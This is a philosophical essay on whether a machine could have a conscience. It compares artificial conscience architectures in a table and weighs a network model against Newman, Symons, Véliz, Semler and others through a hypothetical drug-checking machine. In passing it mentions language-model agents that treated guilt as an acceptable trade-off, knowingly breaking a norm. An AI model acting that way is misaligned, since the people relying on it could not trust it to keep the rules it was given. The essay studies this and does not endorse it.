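| Ethical adaptor | A running total only | Estimates damage before an attack | Laws of war, through the governor | Guilt that removes weapons | Simulation |
| Mechanical conscience | A running total only | Predicts future deviations | Weighted norms, written in advance | "Guilt" that doesn't affect its choices | Simulation |
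| Autobiographical self | Yes, as things the robot itself did | Expectations of its own future | None specified | None specified | Proposal |
| CAIA | Detailed record of its own reasoning | None to speak of | Mostly of efficiency | None | Working program |
| LIDA | Yes, with feelings attached | Tries out scenarios | Rules, objections and habits | Positive and negative values | Partly built |
| VirtuosA | Habits, but no judged past acts | Pictures itself copying a mentor | Values from outside, habits from a mentor | Estimates of reward | Worked out on paper |
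| Jiminy Cricket conscience | None | None | Learned from people's judgements | None | Tested in 25 games |
| Guilt system for language models | Violations only, in one version | Whatever the language model supplies | One prohibition in the instructions | Guilt and satisfaction, as messages | Simulation |

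## Whether a copy of the parts would be a conscience

None of these systems has every part of a conscience, but an engineer could try to combine them. Imagine a machine that checks drug orders on the nurse's ward. Last year it detected the misplaced decimal point but raised no alarm, because its settings gave great weight to not interrupting senior staff. It kept a record of the order, its silence and the patient's injury. Today it detects a similar error, retrieves the record, simulates the next hour and classifies silence as wrong. It also enters a state that its designers call guilt, which makes it much more likely to interrupt, and it sounds the alarm.

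Someone who accepts the network model might argue as follows that such a machine could have a conscience:

1. Conscience is nothing beyond the coordinated working of memory, imagination, judgement, feeling and learned standards.
2. A machine can have each of these in the respect that matters to conscience.
3. If a machine's parts are coordinated in the same way as a person's, they make the same kind of thing.

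Therefore, a machine could have a conscience.

The conclusion is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that the drug checker or any existing machine has a conscience. Someone could also accept the network model for human beings, agreeing that human conscience has no organ of its own, and still reject the conclusion because they doubt that a machine can feel guilt.

### A conviction that one must live morally

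People can know what is right without feeling bound to do it. Symons (2022), in *Why Conscience Matters*, gives the example of someone who believes that theft is wrong but doesn't conclude that she should give up her own petty thefts. He thinks conscience provides the felt conviction she lacks, that she personally must live a moral life. People use practical reason to work out what is right, and conscience commits them to doing it. A soldier who concludes that he is permitted to torture civilians may therefore feel bound in conscience to obey an order to do so. Symons blames this on the soldier's reasoning, not his conscience.

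Symons's view challenges the first premise, though he isn't writing about machines. The drug checker could have every part on the list and still resemble the thief, because classifying silence as wrong doesn't give it any stake in being good. The language-model agents that treated guilt as an acceptable trade-off are a real example of something similar.

A defender of the network model can ask what moves a person to act on the conviction "I must live morally." If the thief needs that conviction to connect "theft is wrong" with her own life, she might need another to connect it with what she does this afternoon. Symons presumably has to say that "I must live morally" moves people without help. But then "I must not keep quiet about this dose" might also move the nurse without help, provided she has learned to care about her patients.

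The defender could instead accept that conscience includes a commitment to morality, and look for the parts of that commitment. The nurse's commitment lasts from one day to the next, so she must retain it somehow. She feels uneasy when she drifts from it, and she uses judgement to work out what it requires. McConnell and Savulescu also say that conscience alone is a bare commitment to morality, and people rely on moral judgement to fill in the detail.

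This second reply makes it harder to build a conscience, because the machine also needs a commitment. Engineers could give it a standing aim to act well that takes priority over its other aims. Symons would ask for more, because he thinks a belief belongs to someone's identity only if she has endorsed it on reflection, held it for a long time and let it shape her whole outlook.

### Newman on duty and taste

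John Henry Newman rejected the first premise. In his *Letter to the Duke of Norfolk* (1875, reproduced on Newman Reader), he says that both Protestants and Catholics would deny that conscience can be broken down into any combination of more basic principles in human nature. He adds that it is neither "a long-sighted selfishness" nor a desire to be consistent with oneself.

Newman's reason depends on a distinction he had drawn five years earlier in the *Grammar of Assent*. He says there, in a passage quoted in Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Newman's Concept of Conscience in His Quest for Moral Truth*, that an act of conscience is indivisible but has two aspects, a moral sense and a sense of duty. Newman Friends International's *Newman, Teacher of Conscience* explains that a person uses the moral sense to judge whether an act is good or evil. Through the sense of duty, she experiences a command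 to do good and avoid evil. Newman called this command "imperative and constraining, like no other dictate in the whole of our experience".

He explained what is special about it by comparing conscience with taste, in a notebook passage quoted in Cottingham's *Newman and the Four Aspects of Conscience*. People distinguish the beautiful from the ugly much as they distinguish right from wrong. But someone who does a thing in an ugly way feels no dread of the future and no "tender sorrow", while someone who has done wrong feels as she would if she had offended her father or another person she revered. Newman thought this feeling must be directed at somebody, and concluded that its object is "an unseen father". He regarded conscience as his best evidence for God's existence. On his account, the drug checker might have something like a moral sense, since it can sort acts as a critic sorts paintings,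 but it would have no sense of duty.

Newman asks where else the command could have come from. Freud would answer that it came from the child's parents. Cottingham replies that this only postpones the question, because the parents must have got it from somewhere too, as Freud recognised. This reply is fair to Freud but less effective against Darwin, whose explanation goes back to the social instincts of animals that had no moral rules to pass on.

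Newman's inference is doubtful for another reason. Suppose an engineer trained a machine to treat some of its own verdicts as orders from a superior it must not disappoint. If the machine inferred that it had a superior, it would be correct, but the superior would be a company. Even a sound inference from a command to a commander doesn't show that the commander has a right to be obeyed.

### Does a mechanism bind anyone?

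The nurse may feel unable to stay silent and still wonder why she ought to obey that feeling. Cottingham raises this problem for Mill, who calls the pain of a bad conscience an "internal sanction". Cottingham argues that a sanction induces people to comply but doesn't give them an authoritative reason to. He also points out that feelings of guilt don't always match obligations. An innocent traveller may blush at customs, and someone who has taken a tranquilliser may know she has done wrong without feeling any discomfort. A complete account of the nurse's attachments, habits and memories could therefore explain why she feels compelled to act on her verdict without settling whether she ought to.

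In a passage that The Catholic Thing (2018) reprints, Newman describes philosophers of his day who drew a more drastic conclusion, that guilt is irrational because nobody has a real choice within an "infinite eternal network of cause and effect". The network model doesn't imply this, because it leaves open whether people have free will. Having causes also doesn't make a belief false or irrational, since the nurse's belief that the dose is ten times too high has causes too.

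A defender might also answer Cottingham by comparing her conscience with her arithmetic. A psychologist could explain how she works out a dose without explaining why the answer is correct, yet nobody concludes that she needs an extra faculty to give arithmetic its authority. Similarly, keeping quiet is wrong because of the harm to the patient. Conscience is how she recognises that reason and responds to it, and she ought to act on it whether or not she feels anything. This also explains why a mistaken conscience can feel as commanding as a sound one.

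Cottingham could reply that such reasons need a source and God is the best candidate. But one can ask why anybody ought to obey God. If the answer is that God is good, goodness seems to have some authority of its own. Cottingham mentions Iris Murdoch, who believed in an objective good without a personal God. He thinks her position faces serious problems, but he presents Newman's argument as a challenge, not a proof.

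The defender's answer limits the first premise, which, even if true, would explain conscience but not the authority of morality. A defender also still has to answer Newman's comparison with taste by explaining why people experience a moral verdict as a command and an aesthetic one only as an opinion. Part of the explanation may be that other people blame, punish and forgive wrongdoing but mostly ignore bad taste. A child who grew up among people who punished ugly drawings might well feel something like remorse about making one.

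### If the parts do all the work

If the parts instead explain everything, it is unclear why anyone needs the word "conscience". Symons considers two versions of this objection. One is that practical reason is enough to explain why people act morally, and the other is that virtues make people responsive to moral reasons. He answers that neither explains why a person commits herself to morality. He criticises Brownlee for sometimes describing conscience as "a set of practical moral skills", which makes it hard to distinguish from practical reason or virtue. He himself calls conscience a "meta-capacity" that makes a person aware of her personal investment in living morally.

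The network model includes no capacity beyond memory, imagination and judgement, but it may not need one. Digestion is only what the stomach, intestines and enzymes do together, yet the word is still useful, because a person can have all these parts and digest badly.

Suppose another nurse has an excellent memory and a vivid imagination, judges her colleagues shrewdly, and feels terrible guilt whenever she is short with her children, but never thinks about her own conduct at work. She has all the parts of a conscience, but they don't work together on what she does to her patients. A colleague who says she has no conscience about her job tells people something they could not learn by testing her memory or her moral opinions.

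If this is right, testing a machine's memory, foresight and moral judgement separately could not show that it has a conscience. To have one, the drug checker would have to apply all three together to its own acts.

### Guilt without feeling

The weakest part of the drug checker is its guilt. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines one that gives to charity, breaks promises and hurts people as human beings do, but feels no pity or remorse. She thinks algorithms already resemble such zombies in some of their functions, and argues that neither can be a moral agent, meaning one who can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.

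Véliz's main argument is about understanding. A woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. She thinks people need to know what some pain and some pleasure are like, but they don't need to have had every kind of pain, since somebody who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

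Véliz says that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, gives people an "internal moral lab". When they imagine injuring someone, they flinch. This resembles Dewey's dramatic rehearsal. A machine that feels nothing could run the same simulation, but Véliz says its values would be at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

She also suggests that a sentient machine would probably need a body like a human one, and that perhaps only biological bodies can feel. She reasons that racing hearts and goose bumps are part of what makes people feel and think as they do. This may be true of people, but it doesn't rule out feelings in other kinds of bodies.

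Patricia Churchland is more cautious, although she traces human conscience to the brain's reward system. In a 2020 TechTalks interview, *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?*, she says that animals need feelings of reward to learn about their environment, but that artificial neural networks may not. "We just don't know," she says. She notes that a network can produce complicated results without proteins or membranes. She adds that engineers may have to give it something like emotions, and that they may be able to.

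Developers have since used numerical rewards to train language models to follow many social norms. So either this kind of learning doesn't require felt reward, or the models feel something. But felt reward could still be necessary for feeling guilty about breaking a norm, even if it isn't necessary for learning one.

Parts of Véliz's case have dated. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm can't decide to give up unethical work. People now change what language models do by giving them reasons, and the models refuse some tasks as wrong. She also argued that programmers can only give a machine rough substitutes for morality. A rule against making people cry, for example, would forbid vaccinating a child. Language models learn largely from examples, and they handle that exception easily. But none of this affects her claim about feeling,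 because a zombie could do all of it.

Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent doesn't need consciousness in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised. On Semler's account, a moral agent needs to be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. People do some of these things without any particular experience. Drivers brake without being aware of every press of the pedal, and someone who has never lost anybody can have the concept of grief. To understand why an act is wrong, a person has to grasp how the reasons support the verdict, which she can show by explaining the connection and applying it to new cases. Semler also thinks first-hand experience contributes less to understanding than people suppose. Someone who has been sad may have little idea what depression is like, and someone who has never been a refugee can see why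 it matters morally that another person is one.

The refugee example is less decisive than it looks, because a person who has never had to flee her home has still been frightened and has probably been homesick. Véliz asks only for some acquaintance with suffering, which everyone in Semler's examples has. To decide between them, we would need someone who had never felt anything and still understood why cruelty is wrong. A machine might be the first such case, but only if people already agreed that it understood.

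Gudmunsen (2023) reaches Semler's conclusion by a different argument in *Artificial Moral Agency*. Gudmunsen argues that people competently judge which non-humans are moral agents but don't know which are conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. That competence is doubtful, since people disagree about whether companies and chimpanzees are moral agents. A concept can also have a condition that is hard to check, an objection Gudmunsen considers.

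Both theses are about moral agency, and even if they are right, a moral agent might lack a conscience. Semler allows that consciousness may be necessary for guilt and shame, and so for some of the ways people hold one another responsible. Consciousness can also make people more trustworthy, because they feel a pang at the thought of breaking a moral rule. Guilt in the ordinary sense is a painful feeling, so a machine that feels nothing can't have it.

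But the second premise is only that a machine can have each part "in the respect that matters". If guilt matters because it brings a wrong back to mind, makes excuses harder to accept and prompts the wrongdoer to make amends, a machine could have a state with the same effects. Suppose the nurse took a drug that removed the pain of guilt but none of its effects. She would still think about last year's patient, apologise to the family and speak up today, and most people would probably say that she still had a conscience.

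But the nurse would remember how guilt felt before she took the drug, and she would know what she meant by "sorry", while the drug checker has no such past. The premise is therefore plausible for memory, imagination and judgement, but unsettled for feeling, and will probably stay that way until somebody can tell whether a machine feels anything.

Véliz also has a practical worry. If people blame the drug checker for last year's silence, they may forget to blame whoever set it to defer to senior staff. Punishing the machine would only be for show. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't settle whether the machine has a conscience. Nurses still have consciences when their ward has trained them to keep quiet and is partly to blame for their silence.

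### Memories that someone can copy or erase

Suppose the drug checker could feel guilt, and the hospital made 499 copies of it, each with the record of last year's silence stored as its own act. All 500 machines would feel guilty about that silence, although 499 of them did not exist at the time. If Locke was right that people are answerable for whatever they are conscious of having done, all 500 would be answerable. If a technician instead deleted the record, the guilt would disappear within a second without anyone having apologised.

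The Frailest Thing's *The Conscience of a Machine*, a blog essay about driverless cars, argues that much of the moral weight of a decision comes afterwards, in "living with" it. The essay assumes that machines can't feel guilt and so will "lose no sleep over their decisions". But its point would apply even to a machine that could feel guilt, if the owner could restore it to its state before the act, because the restored machine would not, in Arendt's terms, have to live with whoever it had become.

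People lose memories too, and Henry Molaison's case suggests they can still keep their standards of conduct. The more important difference is that nobody can return the nurse to the way she was before that shift. Engineers could make the same true of a machine by giving it a single continuous record that nobody can edit or copy. The third premise therefore survives this objection only if "coordinated in the same way" includes having a history that can't be undone.

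In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) thinks that the attempt to build ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of ethics. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. When the nurse tells a student, "I kept quiet once, and I still think about it", the student takes her seriously because it happened to the nurse. If the hospital installed a new copy of the drug checker this morning, the copy could produce the same sentence, but the student would have no reason to be moved by it. Sparrow's argument is persuasive about new copies, but less so about a machine that had worked on the ward for twenty years and corrected its own mistakes there.

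### Standards that a maker chose

The hospital also chose what the drug checker counts as wrong. Gudmunsen argues that designed systems are generally not autonomous and so not responsible for what they do, though some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. The thesis recommends letting artificial agents evolve instead. But an evolved agent doesn't choose its first standards either. If evolution is better than design in this respect, it must be because nobody else shaped the agent for a purpose.

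Such purposes can be controversial. The Magis Center, a Catholic organisation, describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over whether the company could limit the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A Pentagon research chief complained of "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". He attributed this preference to the company rather than to the model.

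People don't choose their first standards either. McConnell and Savulescu note that people may adopt others' moral judgements uncritically, and that changing deeply absorbed values can take them months or years. Developers don't write a language model's standards from nothing, because the model first learns from an enormous amount of text by people who disagree with one another. At this stage a machine's upbringing seems to differ from a child's only in degree.

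The larger difference is that a developer can retrain a model whose standards it dislikes. The nurse's parents could shape what she felt guilty about when she was a child, but now that she is an adult they have to persuade her, and she may persuade them instead. According to Symons, a person's own moral ideals give her a standpoint from which to criticise her profession, and she loses it if she adapts to whatever other people demand. A machine would therefore have such a standpoint only for as long as its developer allowed.

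Makers may have good reasons for keeping this power. Even so, outside control seems to threaten the independence of a conscience more than its existence. If a government sends a dissident to a camp and eventually changes what he feels guilty about, he still judges his own acts by standards he accepts, and suffers when he breaks them. It would be more natural to say that the government had corrupted his conscience than that it had abolished it.

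Copying makes the problem worse. TechTalks suggested to Churchland that people sometimes challenge their society's norms because their brains and experiences differ, whereas copies of an AI system are identical. She answered that nobody yet knows enough about brains to say how much this matters. The nurse began to doubt her ward's rule about seniors when she heard a colleague question it. The risk is that if every drug checker in the country had the same mistaken standard, none of them would be in a position to question it.

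### Calling a program's rules a conscience

The Frailest Thing's essay is more about how applying the word "conscience" to machines may change people than about whether machines will have one. People first called a computer's storage "memory" by analogy with their own. Then they began to think of human memory as storage, forgetting how much it has to do with perception and identity. The essay predicts that the same could happen to conscience: if people call a program's rules its conscience, they may come to regard their own guilt and pity as faults in the system. It ends with the Spanish writer Miguel de Unamuno's story about the Athenian lawgiver Solon weeping for his dead son. When a pedant asked why he wept, since it did no good, Solon replied that he wept precisely because it did no good.

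The essay offers no evidence that this is happening to conscience, and its example is only partly convincing, because psychologists have spent decades showing that people reconstruct their memories instead of retrieving stored copies. But the network model is particularly vulnerable to the danger, because some of its defenders describe conscience in terms of weights and links, which they borrow from computing. A nurse who thought of her remorse as a score would naturally look for the quickest way to lower it, and might not think of the family who are still owed an apology.

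In *Conscience and the Ends of Humanity*, the theologian William Schweiker treats conscience as a clue to what it means to be human, and asks whether AI signals the end of humanity as people know it. He gave the paper as the keynote at a Yale conference in April 2025, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Prof. Schweiker Delivers Keynote at Yale Divinity School Conference on AI* (2025). He writes as a Christian humanist who accepts that human beings are technological creatures as well as biological, social and religious ones. He acknowledges that critics have called conscience a tyrant, a product of race and class, and a form of self-torture.

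Schweiker's approach doesn't rule out a machine with a conscience, because a clue to being human need not be something that only humans have. It does help explain why many people would be uneasy saying that a drug checker has a conscience. For now, a hospital could call the machine's guilt score an error score without losing anything.
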